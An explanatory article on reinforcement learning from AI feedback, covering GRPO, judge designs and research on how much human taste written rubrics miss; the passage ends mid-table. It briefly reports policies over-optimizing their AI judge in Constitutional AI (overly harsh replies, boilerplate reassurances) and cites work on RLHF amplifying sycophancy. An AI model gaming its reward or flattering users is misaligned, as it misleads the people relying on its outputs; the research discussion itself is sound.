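# Effects of reinforcement learning from AI feedback on capabilities that are hard to articulate

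## What is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, and which capabilities are hard to articulate?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) trains a language model on an AI model's judgements. The model in training writes several answers to a prompt, a judging model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the first model's weights to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The method grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people do the judging. RLAIF is attractive partly because it is cheaper. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* that labels from a model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people. RLAIF can also train models on work that no program can mark, such as essays, advice and fiction.

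Some of what makes such work good is hard to put into words. An editor can tell within a page that a story's voice is wrong, and an experienced researcher can tell that a question isn't worth a year's work, but neither could write a rule that would let a stranger make the same judgments. A judging model often works from written criteria. When a developer trains a model against such a judge, the effect on these capabilities depends first on how the training works.

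### The training loop

The *policy* is the model in training, the *judge* is the model that scores its outputs, and the *reference model* is usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. A common algorithm that connects them is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper by the Chinese developer DeepSeek on training a model for mathematics. GRPO's arithmetic is the same for any subject, so the example here uses a ghost story and invented numbers.

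The prompt asks for an opening paragraph. The policy writes a group of outputs, four in this case (DeepSeek's run used 64 per question), and the judge gives them 8, 7, 5 and 4 out of 10. The algorithm then turns each score $r_i$ into an *advantage*, which is its distance from the group's average in units of the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

The mean here is 6 and the standard deviation is 1.58.

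| Opening | Judge's score | Distance from mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | +2 | +1.26 |
| B | 7 | +1 | +0.63 |
| C | 5 | −1 | −0.63 |
| D | 4 | −2 | −1.26 |

The update depends only on how a paragraph's score compares with the others in its group. B's score of 7 makes the model more likely to produce it because the other paragraphs scored lower. If the group had averaged 9, the same score would have made B less likely.

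The algorithm then updates the policy's weights to raise the probability of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in openings A and B and lower the probability of those in C and D, in proportion to the advantage. A clipping rule limits how far one group of samples can move these probabilities. If a word in A had a probability of 0.10 when the policy generated it and the clip is set at 20%, the training objective gives no further gain for raising that probability above 0.12. For a word in D with the same starting probability, there is no further gain for going below 0.08. DeepSeek made only one update per batch of samples, so the new and old probabilities started out equal and clipping had no effect.

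The *KL penalty* (for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are) discourages the policy from wandering away from the reference model. For each token, *DeepSeekMath* estimates the distance as

$$D = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\pi_\theta$ are the probabilities that the reference model and the policy give to that token. When they agree, $D$ is zero. If the reference gives a word 0.10 and the policy has climbed to 0.20, $D$ is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1, or about 0.19. A coefficient β weights the penalty, and DeepSeek set β to 0.04, so doubling the word's probability costs the objective less than 0.01. Next to an advantage of 1.26 that is a weak leash. It still adds up over many updates, because the advantages within a group cancel out while the penalty always pulls towards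 the reference.

Some recipes remove or weaken the KL penalty that keeps the model close to a reference model. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) omits it for simplicity and to save memory. In iterative GRPO, DeepSeek replaces the reference model with the current policy at the start of each round, so the penalty limits how far the model moves in each round but not in total.

*FIPO* (2026) points out that GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, whatever that token contributed. If A has one superb sentence and three dull ones, all four get the same advantage. DeepSeek also tried scoring each step of a solution separately, which suits a proof better than a paragraph of fiction. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges the advantages in groups with little variation, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, lists among GRPO's biases.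 If the judge had returned 6.2, 6.1, 5.9 and 5.8, the advantages in the table would be exactly the same. A tenth of a point from a judge of fiction may well be noise, but training would respond to it as strongly as to a real difference.

If the judge gives all four openings the same score, every advantage is zero. So training can't directly reward a quality that the judge doesn't detect. That quality becomes more or less common depending on what else is in the same paragraph.

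### Where the scores come from

The training loop does not specify how the judge produces its scores, and developers have used the name "AI feedback" for several methods.

The oldest form is a *reward model trained on AI preferences*. Lee and colleagues show a large model a text and two candidate responses, and record the probabilities it assigns to answering "1" or "2". They repeat the question with the candidates swapped, since models tend to favour one position, and average the results. The label keeps the averaged probabilities, such as 60/40, rather than just the preferred response. A smaller network, the reward model, learns to score responses to match these preferences, and its scores serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

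*Direct scoring* skips the intermediate network and has the judge rate each output from 1 to 10 during training. Lee and colleagues average the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, rather than taking the most likely rating. For example, a judge that puts 50% on a 7, 30% on an 8 and 20% on a 5 gives a score of 6.9.

In *rubric marking*, the judge marks a response against a written list of weighted criteria, and the marks are added up. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that researchers first used rubrics for evaluation and more recently as training rewards. It contrasts them with "holistic" judges, which return a single verdict. For a ghost story, a rubric might award three points for a concrete setting and two for an unexplained detail. The total is a *proxy reward*, a number that stands in for the quality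 the developer wants.

In *self-scoring*, the policy or a copy of it acts as the judge, in any of the forms above. In one of Lee and colleagues' experiments, the judge was the same checkpoint from which the policy started. In self-rewarding language models, the judge instead changes along with the policy.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also trains the policy on scores from a reward model, because people can't score millions of outputs during training. It differs from reinforcement learning from AI feedback in who chose between the two answers in each of the reward model's training examples. People can choose without giving reasons, and a reward model trained on enough of their choices may learn patterns that nobody has described, whereas an AI judge applying a written principle starts from what someone was able to put into words.

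In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the reward comes from a program instead of AI feedback. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a checker that gives 1 if the output's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. If one of four solutions is right, its advantage is +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. The reward doesn't depend on opinion, but it also gives a correct solution no extra credit for elegance.

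### From Constitutional AI to current practice

*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced both the term and the method of reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The researchers wanted to train an assistant to refuse harmful requests without being evasive, and to do so without human labels for harm. In the first stage, a model trained only to be helpful answered a harmful prompt, criticised its answer using a written principle, and rewrote it. Supervised fine-tuning (further training on example texts) on the rewritten answers produced the starting policy. In the second stage, that policy wrote pairs of answers, and a separate model picked the less harmful answer in each pair, using a principle drawn at random from a list of 16. The researchers then trained a reward model on the resulting 182,831 AI comparisons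 for harmlessness and on 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

Crowdworkers rated the resulting models as more harmless than models trained on human labels for harm. The comparison is somewhat biased toward AI feedback, because these crowdworkers were told to prefer thoughtful answers over evasive ones. The workers who produced the older human labels had no such instruction, and Bai and colleagues suspect that they had been rewarding evasiveness.

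The paper also reports an early case of a policy over-optimizing for its judge's preferences. After too much training, models became overly harsh or ended their answers to hostile prompts with boilerplate assuring the user that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". The judge probably rated any one of those sentences as kind. One remedy was to rewrite the principles to discourage overreaction, which works well when someone can describe the fault. Others included using all 16 principles and keeping the judge's uncertainty in the labels. The team's qualitative impression was that these changes helped.

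Lee and colleagues at Google directly compared human and AI labels on the same task, which Anthropic's paper did not do. They used Google's PaLM 2 models, with a large version as the judge and the smallest as the policy, and had people rank the outputs. The baseline was the same small model with supervised fine-tuning only.

| Human evaluation | AI feedback | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred over baseline, summarisation | 71% | 73% |
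| Preferred over baseline, helpful dialogue | 63% | 64% |
| Rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 88% | 76% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant. When evaluators compared the two trained models directly, they preferred the one trained with AI feedback 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on dialogue, which is essentially a tie. Both trained models wrote longer answers than the baseline, which can sway human raters, but both still beat it after a correction for length. When the judge was as small as the policy, people preferred the trained summariser to the baseline 68% of the time. With direct scoring by a small judge, they preferred it 74% of the time. In helpful dialogue, where the judge and starting policy were the same checkpoint, the figure was 66%.

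These results are strong evidence that AI labels can replace human ones for ordinary assistant work, but they provide much less evidence about taste. The summaries were of Reddit posts, and an average win rate can't show whether two models that tie overall are good at the same things. For example, one might write plainer summaries and the other livelier ones.

*A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) calls into question how much AI feedback itself contributes. Open-source developers at the time typically fine-tuned a base model on answers written by GPT-3.5, then trained it on preferences from GPT-4, a stronger model. The second step brought large gains, over ten percentage points in some cases. But fine-tuning the base models on GPT-4's answers, with no preference training, matched or beat the full pipeline for every base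 model tested. When GPT-4 both wrote the examples and judged the responses, the preference step added little or nothing, which suggests that much of the apparent benefit of AI feedback had come from the weakness of GPT-3.5's examples in the first step.

They suggest that this happens because preference training can only choose among outputs that the policy already produces, and they illustrate the idea with a simulation. In a toy problem with 100 possible actions, a strong teacher's choices centred around the 80th percentile of quality and a weak student's around the 40th. The student did better by imitating the teacher than by training on perfectly accurate preferences between its own attempts, because almost none of those attempts were good enough to reinforce.

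This result is limited in that models rather than people did the grading. The grader also supplied the training preferences, which should have favoured AI feedback, so the result is more striking. The main experiments used direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to a fixed set of preference pairs and skips the sampling loop described above. Sharma and colleagues claim only that replacing humans with models in the standard pipeline can be a poor use of a strong model, and they expect AI feedback to do better when the preference data include better attempts. Imitation also needs a stronger teacher, which the developer of the strongest model doesn't have. Still, the explanation applies to hard-to-articulate qualities such as a distinctive voice, which the loop can strengthen only if the policy sometimes produces one and the judge sometimes scores it higher.

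By 2025 developers were using AI feedback and program-checked rewards together in the same training. Kimi's page about K2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released that year, describes the main difficulty as covering both verifiable tasks, typically maths and competition coding, and non-verifiable ones, such as writing a research report. On non-verifiable tasks, K2 judges its own outputs by ranking them in pairs against rubrics. Some rubrics state general values, some block tricks that raise scores without improving quality, and others were written by human annotators for particular kinds of request. Most of these criteria aren't binding, and the judge can weigh them against its own standards. The developer also keeps updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, on the theory that better judgement there carries over to writing. Researchers were still working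 on rubric-based rewards for open-ended tasks in 2026, and *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* calls extending reinforcement learning to creative writing and brainstorming an open challenge, because there is no ground truth to check against.

### Verifiable, articulable and tacit qualities

K2's developer sorts tasks into verifiable and non-verifiable. For the present question it's more useful to sort qualities, since a single piece of work has several kinds at once. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, write the preference that people show for a text $X$ as a sum:

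$$P(X) = V(X) + A(X) + T(X) + \epsilon(X)$$

$V$ is the *verifiable* part, which a program can check, such as whether a software patch passes its tests. $A$ is the *articulable* part, which a program can't check but which a sentence can describe well enough for a reader or a judging model to assess it, such as whether an article's cited source supports the claim beside it. $T$ is the *tacit* part, which people agree on when they see it but can't fully put into words or rules. A story's voice is a standard example. The last term, $\epsilon$, holds noise and purely personal preference. It needs to be separate from $T$, which covers only qualities that people agree on.

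Their example is a highly cited research paper. Its experiments are reproducible (verifiable), its baselines are appropriate (articulable), and its presentation is elegant (tacit). Software has the same layers. A patch can pass every test and still seem clumsy to the maintainers, who decide whether to merge it.

Michael Polanyi, a chemist who turned to philosophy, described tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), arguing that "we can know more than we can tell". For example, a person can recognise an acquaintance's face among thousands but can't say how. He didn't think this gap was temporary, because skilled judgement relies on many particulars that the person attends *from* while attending *to* the whole, and inspecting them one by one breaks up that whole.

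The sociologist Harry Collins, in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), thought that this grouped together three different kinds of knowledge. Relational tacit knowledge goes unsaid only because of circumstances, such as when a laboratory keeps a trick secret or nobody realises that a visitor needs telling. Enough effort could make it explicit. Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the body, such as knowing how to ride a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a social group, and an individual gets it by living among the people who share it. Examples include knowing how far a joke can go at a funeral and, plausibly, knowing what this year's readers will find fresh.

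Collins's distinction matters when a rubric misses something. The missing part may be merely relational, in which case a better rubric would catch it. Only a shortfall that remains after a serious attempt to write everything down suggests anything deeper. That is why Spangher and colleagues speak of an *articulability gap*, the part of shared preference that a model trained directly on examples can predict but a model limited to written criteria and programs can't. They found this gap in all seven fields they studied, including mathematics and software. They claim to have ruled out a number of other explanations, but not to have shown that the gap consists of tacit knowledge in Polanyi's or Collins's sense.

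They also pair each layer with a training method: programs with RLVR, written criteria with RLAIF, and direct learning from examples with RLHF. The link between written criteria and RLAIF is loose. The simplest prompt that Lee and colleagues gave their judge essentially asked which response was better, without supplying any criteria. A judge given such a prompt can draw on anything it absorbed from human writing, stated or not. Lee and colleagues also tried detailed instructions like those given to human raters, but these brought the judge closer to human preferences on only some tasks. AI feedback and written criteria overlap heavily in current practice, but they aren't the same, so a result about rubrics doesn't automatically apply to every AI judge.

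### Rarer, harder to bring out, or gone

Suppose that before training, one in five of a model's ghost stories had a deadpan voice. After training, a tester samples ten stories and finds none that are deadpan. Training may have destroyed the capability, but the result is also consistent with other states of the model.

The deadpan voice may have become *rarer by default*. If its share of outputs fell from 20% to 1%, a set of ten samples will contain no example of it about 90% of the time, but a user who asks for deadpan will still get it. *Narrowing* is a loss of variety in what the model produces unprompted. One would expect it from the loop above, because the loop shifts probability from some outputs to others.

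Or the voice may have become *harder to elicit*. A plain request now produces the house style with a joke added, but a long prompt with sample passages, or a short fine-tuning on a few deadpan stories, brings the old voice back. The capability is still in the weights, but the usual prompt no longer elicits it.

The other possibility is *erosion*, where the capability is gone in the sense that neither prompting nor light retraining restores it. The definition has to refer to a test of this kind because a language model gives every token some probability above zero, so no story is strictly impossible. Enough retraining will teach a deadpan voice even to a model that never had one, so a quick recovery is evidence that the capability survived only if it is clearly quicker than first-time learning in a comparable model.

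## How much of human judgement escapes written criteria?

To measure how much written criteria leave out, Spangher and colleagues collected decisions that people had already made for their own reasons, such as patches that maintainers merged, patents that examiners granted, papers that won prizes and stories that Reddit users upvoted. Their dataset, CreativePreferences, contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million such judgements, organised into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: software, mathematics, law and policy, academic papers, journalism, fiction and humour.

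The people in the dataset were not trying to please a researcher, which is a real advantage over paying raters to compare texts. But an upvote also depends on the hour of posting, and a citation on what is fashionable in a subfield. Only about 16 million of the 317 million judgements were recorded individually, and the rest come from totals of votes, likes and follows.

### Three predictors and two gaps

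For each task, the researchers trained three models on the same human decisions to predict which texts people had preferred. The models differ in the information they receive about each text.

The first model is given only the results of programs, such as whether a patch passes its tests or how a story's paragraphs vary in length. The second also gets marks from a language model, which scores the text on one written criterion at a time. For fiction, one criterion is that the prose has no stumbles when read aloud. The third, the "full model", is a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on the texts as well as the marks. It can use any pattern in the wording that correlates with being preferred, including patterns no one has named.

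Story upvotes are a good example. Models are measured by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen popular story above a randomly chosen less popular one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Predictor | AUC | Above guessing | Share of the full model's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | 0.612 | 0.112 | 38% |
| Programs and written criteria | 0.665 | 0.165 | 57% |
| Full model | 0.792 | 0.292 | 100% |

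Subtracting the first row from the second gives the *verifiability gap*, 0.053, which is what words capture and programs don't. Subtracting the second from the third gives the articulability gap, 0.127. The articulable share of preference is then

$$\frac{0.665 - 0.5}{0.792 - 0.5} \approx 57\%$$

This is a share of what the full model can predict, and the full model is far from perfect. The calculation leaves out anything else readers share that an 8-billion-parameter model failed to learn. The second predictor makes rubrics look better than they often are in practice, because it learned how much weight to give each criterion from thousands of human decisions. A developer who writes a rubric for training often has to pick the weights by hand.

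### Have they found all the criteria?

The subtraction is useful only if the written criteria are close to the best possible. Spangher and colleagues searched for such criteria with four automated methods. One shows a language model some texts with their outcomes and asks for criteria that separate the winners from the losers, then shows it the examples those criteria get wrong and asks again. They also drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and reworded the marking instructions until the marks stopped becoming more reliable. For story upvotes, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from 0.607 to 0.665, and the curve flattened at about 0.668.

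A flat curve could still mean that the search had run out of ideas. To put a number on what it missed, they borrowed capture-recapture from ecology. An ecologist who traps animals, tags them and releases them can estimate how many remain unseen from how often the next trapping brings in untagged ones. Here the animals are criteria. Let $\mu$ be the fraction of the last round's proposals that nobody had proposed before, and $G$ the AUC that the search has added so far. Then

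$$\text{value of undiscovered criteria} \leq G \cdot \frac{\mu}{1-\mu}$$

For stories, $G$ was 0.015, and 36.7% of the last round's proposals were new. The other 63.3% matched criteria already found. If the undiscovered criteria add no more relative to their share of proposals than those already found, they add at most 0.015 × 0.367 / 0.633, or about 0.009. That would raise the written criteria to 0.674, still far below 0.792.

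The bound's weak point is its assumption that the search finds the valuable criteria first, because a criterion that is both rare and very valuable would invalidate it. The researchers calculate that, for stories, one such criterion would have to be worth 22 times the gain from the best round of the search, which seems unlikely. For joke upvotes, it would only have to match that gain, which seems quite possible.

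They also tested the bound by pretending to stop each search early and checking whether the later rounds found more than the bound allowed. According to a footnote, it held at all 30 stopping points, but in the appendix table it held at 18. Most of the failures were in the early rounds, and from the third round onwards it held in 13 of 16 cases.

When the researchers ran other published methods on the same tasks and pooled all the criteria, the AUC for stories rose from 0.665 to 0.703, though the bound had allowed a rise of only 0.009. The pooled criteria beat the bound on ten of thirteen tasks, so the bound works as an estimate of what the same search would find next, but much less well as a limit on what anyone could write down. The researchers then compute a new ceiling from the pooled criteria, which cuts the average share of preference that the criteria miss from 38% to 21% over the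 thirteen tasks. The gap disappears on two tasks (which BBC articles were most read, and which public comments changed a regulation) and remains on the other eleven. For stories, the articulable share rises from 57% to about 73%.

### Is the full model cheating?

The gap could also be too large because the full model has learned things unrelated to quality. The first answer posted to a question may collect more votes simply because it was first. If the full model can work out from the text which answer came first, it can predict votes better, and that improvement would be mistaken for taste.

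Spangher and colleagues test for these *spurious variables* in three ways. They scramble the words of a text and score it again. If a criterion called "pacing" still predicts upvotes on scrambled stories, it measures vocabulary or length. They also compare texts only with others of similar length or age, to see whether a criterion still has predictive power. Finally, they have a language model classify whether a feature concerns the work or its circumstances. As a check, they planted a fake cue by adding a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones, and the tests caught a criterion that detected the mark but was disguised as "typographic closure after the punchline".

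For stories, the researchers classed 70 variables as spurious. Removing the influence of these variables lowered the full model's AUC by about 0.05 from 0.79, on a curve heading towards 0.73. But some of the 70 are debatable. Staccato paragraphing and the amount of dialogue punctuation are among the most predictive, and a fiction editor might well call them style. The researchers accept that no statistic can settle which variables are spurious, since that depends on what one means by quality, and they treat the lowered figure as conservative.

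Taking the pessimistic figure from each exercise, 0.73 for the full model and 0.712 for the pooled criteria with their bound added, shrinks the gap from 0.127 to about 0.02. This understates the gap, because removing the spurious variables would lower the criteria's score as well. Still, it shows that the evidence that a gap exists is much stronger than the evidence for its size.

### Results by field

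Spangher and colleagues report that in software, mathematics, journalism and law, written criteria and programs together capture at least 85% of the preference that the full model can predict. In humour, fiction and peer review, the figure is 61–85%. These figures summarise each field, and individual tasks vary a lot. The uncaptured share ranges from 8% to 26% across tasks in mathematics and from 8% to 28% in software, the two fields where developers rely most on rewards from programs.

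Humour is in the lower group, yet the researchers also describe it as highly articulable. Both descriptions are roughly right, since criteria capture about 85% of the predictable preference in joke upvotes, which puts that task at the top of the lower group and well above what the researchers expected. Only 34% of humour's articulable preference can be checked by code, the lowest share in any field. Results are less consistent for other kinds of humour. In the comparison with pooled criteria, the widest gap (0.153) was for a contest in which a television show's staff picked the best joke hashtags, although that task had only 80 preferred entries.

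The strongest joke criteria were "misdirection/reveal" and "virality/shareability". The second is an odd criterion because it nearly restates the outcome. To apply it, a judge must already know what people like to share, which the rubric doesn't explain. The researchers similarly describe articulability as relative to the judge. So "85% articulable" means that a language model trained on a huge amount of human writing can apply the criteria. Someone unfamiliar with the culture might do much worse with the same list.

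### More people judging, wider gap

Criteria explain the choices of experts better than those of crowds. For academic papers, criteria accounted for 64% of what the full model could predict about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. The difference was larger for fiction, where criteria predicted which stories made best-of lists as well as the full model did, but accounted for only 57% of the preference in upvotes. Across 28 tasks, the gap between the criteria and the full model tended to be larger when more people were involved in each decision (correlation of 0.46).

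Spangher and colleagues connect this with Collins's collective tacit knowledge, the kind that belongs to a group. The results also fit more ordinary explanations. A prize committee often has to justify its choice, which would push it towards reasons it can state, and crowds respond to popularity itself. The researchers did rule out the possibility that the gap is just larger wherever the outcome is harder to predict (the correlation is 0.09). But a correlation across 28 quite different tasks can do little more than suggest a cause, and the differences between 64%, 61% and 58% are small.

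In these data, written criteria miss the most human judgement where thousands of ordinary readers vote. This complicates the intuition that expert judgement is the hardest part of taste to write down.

### What the criteria miss

The texts on which the two models disagree most include a BBC article, "Why is Archie not a prince?", and a now famous machine-learning paper on graph convolutional networks. The article was among the BBC's most-read. The full model gave it an 86% chance of being so, and the criteria model gave it 10%. The full model gave the paper a 96% chance of being highly cited, and the criteria model gave it 30%, presumably because good abstracts usually report results and this one has no numerical result.

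For each task, two annotators read 50 texts for which the gap was large and described what the texts had in common. In 62% of the texts, they pointed to a feature of the text itself, mostly clear writing or a twist. In 22%, they pointed to something that depends on other texts, mostly novelty.

People could name these qualities, but adding them to the rubric did little to close the gap. When the researchers added descriptions that language models had drafted from such texts, the gap shrank on only six of fifteen tasks, by 0.025 at most. One new criterion was whether a joke used a move that regular readers would find low-effort or overused, and the judge marked 99% of jokes as using one.

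A judge that reads one joke at a time cannot compare it with the other jokes in the forum. Regular readers have seen hundreds of them, and so has the full model in training. Freshness may therefore seem impossible to put into words partly because the judge lacks this context, which a developer could supply by showing it a sample of earlier work. Spangher and colleagues leave open whether familiarity should count as taste, and in the joke task they treat a measure of it as spurious.

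### What happens when the criteria choose

A gap in AUC matters in practice only if it changes which text is ranked first. On 16 tasks, the researchers took groups of human-written texts, such as all the answers to one question, and compared the text each model ranked first with the one people had chosen. The full model did better on 13 tasks. When the two models disagreed about which paper would be highly cited, the full model was right 4.4 times as often as the criteria-based model. For story upvotes, it was right 1.5 times as often.

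They then claim, more boldly, that the more a preference model emphasises articulated criteria, the more unarticulated preference it loses, while the reverse isn't true. The experiment behind this claim is smaller than the claim suggests. For each prompt, three language models wrote 18 responses between them under six instructions (one asked for polished literary prose, another for a casual reply from a phone), and the researchers added human responses. The articulated model and the full model each ranked all the responses. On average, the full model's top-ranked response was at about the 70th percentile of the articulated model's ranking, while the articulated model's top-ranked response was at only about the 60th percentile of the full model's.

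A response picked at random would land at the 50th percentile on average, so choosing by the criteria still did slightly better than chance, as scored by the full model. "Loses" is a strong word for a gain that was smaller than the full model could have achieved. The asymmetry is partly built in, as the researchers acknowledge, because the full model captures most of what the criteria measure and has learned other things they don't cover. No human readers judged the generated texts, so both rankings could be wrong.

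The main limitation of this experiment is that it didn't train a writing model. The two models only ranked finished texts, and Spangher and colleagues leave a reinforcement-learning run to future work. The result shows that the two scoring methods prefer different stories, but not what a policy would do after thousands of updates against either one.

In their example of such a disagreement, the prompt concerned a necromancer with unusual uses for his powers. The articulated model chose a scene between a master and an apprentice that was half dialogue and had full marks for escalation and payoff. The full model chose a first-person account with no dialogue, and each model ranked the other's choice around tenth out of 22. The criteria did cover voice, and the articulated model's choice scored zero on both of the criteria for it. The problem is more likely that the judge's marks for voice didn't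 predict upvotes well enough to get much weight, which a longer list of criteria wouldn't fix.

### Weak judges and noise

The criteria may be fine but badly applied by the judge. On story upvotes, Spangher and colleagues gave the same 45 criteria to five different judges. With the weakest, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the written criteria raised the AUC only from the programs' 0.612 to 0.619. With the strongest, Google's Gemma 4 at 31 billion parameters, they raised it to 0.660. So the value of a rubric depends heavily on the judge. Spangher and colleagues extrapolate that an ideal judge would add at most another 0.031 on any task, and pooling the marks of seven judges on two tasks added 0.005 or less. This is decent evidence that a weak judge isn't the whole explanation. But the judges were open-weight models of at most 70 billion parameters, so the extrapolation to an ideal judge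 may be unreliable.

Random noise in the votes is a poor explanation for the gap between the two models, because neither model can predict noise in texts it hasn't seen. The researchers isolated the part of the full model's score that couldn't be reconstructed from the criteria and added it to the articulated model. On stories, this raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.773, closing 85% of the gap. The full model has therefore learned something beyond the criteria that predicts new human decisions. This could still be an undetected spurious cue, which is a more serious alternative explanation than noise.

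No domain expert wrote a rubric for the study, so a good editor with plenty of time might write a better one than the automated search found. The researchers trained the full model only once for each task, so the smaller gaps are uncertain. They also acknowledge that ruling out rival explanations doesn't prove that what remains is tacit knowledge.

### Trained and untrained judges of fiction

Most developers who use AI feedback ask a capable model which of two stories is better, rather than fitting 144 criteria to human data. In *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2026) tested judges of this kind on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from the same Reddit forum that supplied Spangher's story upvotes. To make the votes more trustworthy, they used only pairs in which the more popular story was posted later, so it couldn't have won by being online longer. They also balanced the pairs so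 that longer stories won no more often than shorter ones.

| Judge | Agreement with readers' votes |
|---|---|
| Small open models, untrained | 56–60% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best untrained judge tested | 73% |
| Models trained on 43,827 other pairs | 78% |
| A trained model that writes out its reasoning first | 72% |
| A simple model using only nameable features | 61% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, so 73% doesn't show how well the best current judge would do. The comparison is still useful because the trained judges were small (the best had 8 billion parameters) and beat much larger models that hadn't been given the forum's votes. The small judges learned something from examples that the larger models hadn't got from general knowledge and written instructions.

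The fourth row shows that a trained judge was less accurate when asked to explain itself before choosing. Writing out reasons may pull a judge towards the qualities that are easy to describe. But these judges learned to imitate explanations written by GPT-4.1, so they may instead have learned mediocre reasons. Accuracy with written reasoning also rose with model size, up to 74%, which suggests that some of the harm comes from small models reasoning badly.

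Fein and colleagues also tested whether their best judge could predict readers' preferences between stories written by models. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, the judge picked the best and worst for each prompt, and 46 crowdworkers compared the two. They agreed with the judge 56.4% of the time, a small margin over chance for a comparison between the best and worst of 64 stories. A judge that has learned readers' preferences from human-written stories may be much less accurate on the stories a policy generates.

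### Conventions that the rubric leaves out

Human raters sometimes follow conventions that are not in the rubric. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared several kinds of judge with human ratings on 5,003 judgements from seven public benchmarks. Three of the judges were fast, cheap language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Two others, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, were "decision models", which return a probability for each permitted answer without an explanation. All the judges received the same criteria.

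Jev and the language models, acting as judges, agreed with one another more than they agreed with people on every set of ratings that used graded levels. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.66 with one another on ratings of chatbot replies, but only 0.31 with the human labels. They also tended to be stricter than people. On essays by learners of English, 36.3% of the human labels were at level 4 or 5 out of 5, while none of these judges gave more than 4.2% of its marks at those levels.

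Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters had conventions for using the scale that the criteria left out. The top level for grammar mentions native-like English, and someone who marks learners' essays all day may use that label more generously than a model that applies it literally. If so, the missing knowledge is relational in Collins's sense, and a few sample essays for each level could supply it.

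They inferred these conventions from the judges' mistakes, so the idea is exploratory. For most of the benchmarks, they haven't compared their version of the criteria with the raters' instructions, which may have stated the convention outright. Nearly half of the essay labels fell exactly between two levels and were rounded up, which makes people look more generous than they were. The Decider's results also don't fit the idea. In one configuration it matched the essay labels 51.0% of the time, about as often as individual raters matched one another (51.4%), while the other judges matched them 13% to 30% of the time. Its training data include human ratings from another of the benchmarks, so it may have learned how people tend to use such scales, but this is a guess.

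The pattern of errors matters for training whatever its cause. On the graded ratings, the language models repeated Jev's most confident mistakes 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More reasoning effort and more expensive models made little difference, and the median verdict of several judges never significantly beat the best single judge. A second judge added to catch the first one's mistakes will often agree with the first even when the first is wrong.

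## Why might optimising a partial score damage what it leaves out?

Spangher and colleagues' two models ranked stories that already existed. In reinforcement learning, the policy keeps writing new ones, and thousands of updates push it towards whatever the judge scores highly. A quality that the judge doesn't score can improve or get worse. Early in training, this depends mostly on whether high-scoring outputs have more of it than low-scoring ones.

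### The covariance rule

Let $R(y)$ be the judge's score for an output $y$. Training with a KL penalty looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[R] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The solution takes the reference model's probabilities and reweights them by score:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, substitute it back in. The objective becomes $\beta \log Z - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$. A one-point advantage in score multiplies an output's relative probability by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 7.4 when β is 0.5 and 1.2 when β is 5. A larger penalty flattens the reweighting, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026)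 notes.

Now take some quality $u$ that the judge doesn't score, such as a story's voice. When the reweighting is gentle, its average under the new policy is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[u] \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[u] + \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(u, R)}{\beta}$$

The covariance is positive if high-scoring outputs tend to have better voice and negative if they tend to have worse voice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) also expresses the exact change in a behaviour as a covariance under the starting policy.

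Suppose a policy can write only four stories, all equally likely, and β is 0.5. The judge scores two of the stories 1 and the other two 0. The last two columns give two different sets of values for the stories' voice.

| Story | Judge's score | Probability before | Probability after | Voice, case A | Voice, case B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | 44% | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 44% | 0.6 | 0.7 |
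| 3 | 0 | 25% | 6% | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 25% | 6% | 0.7 | 0.6 |

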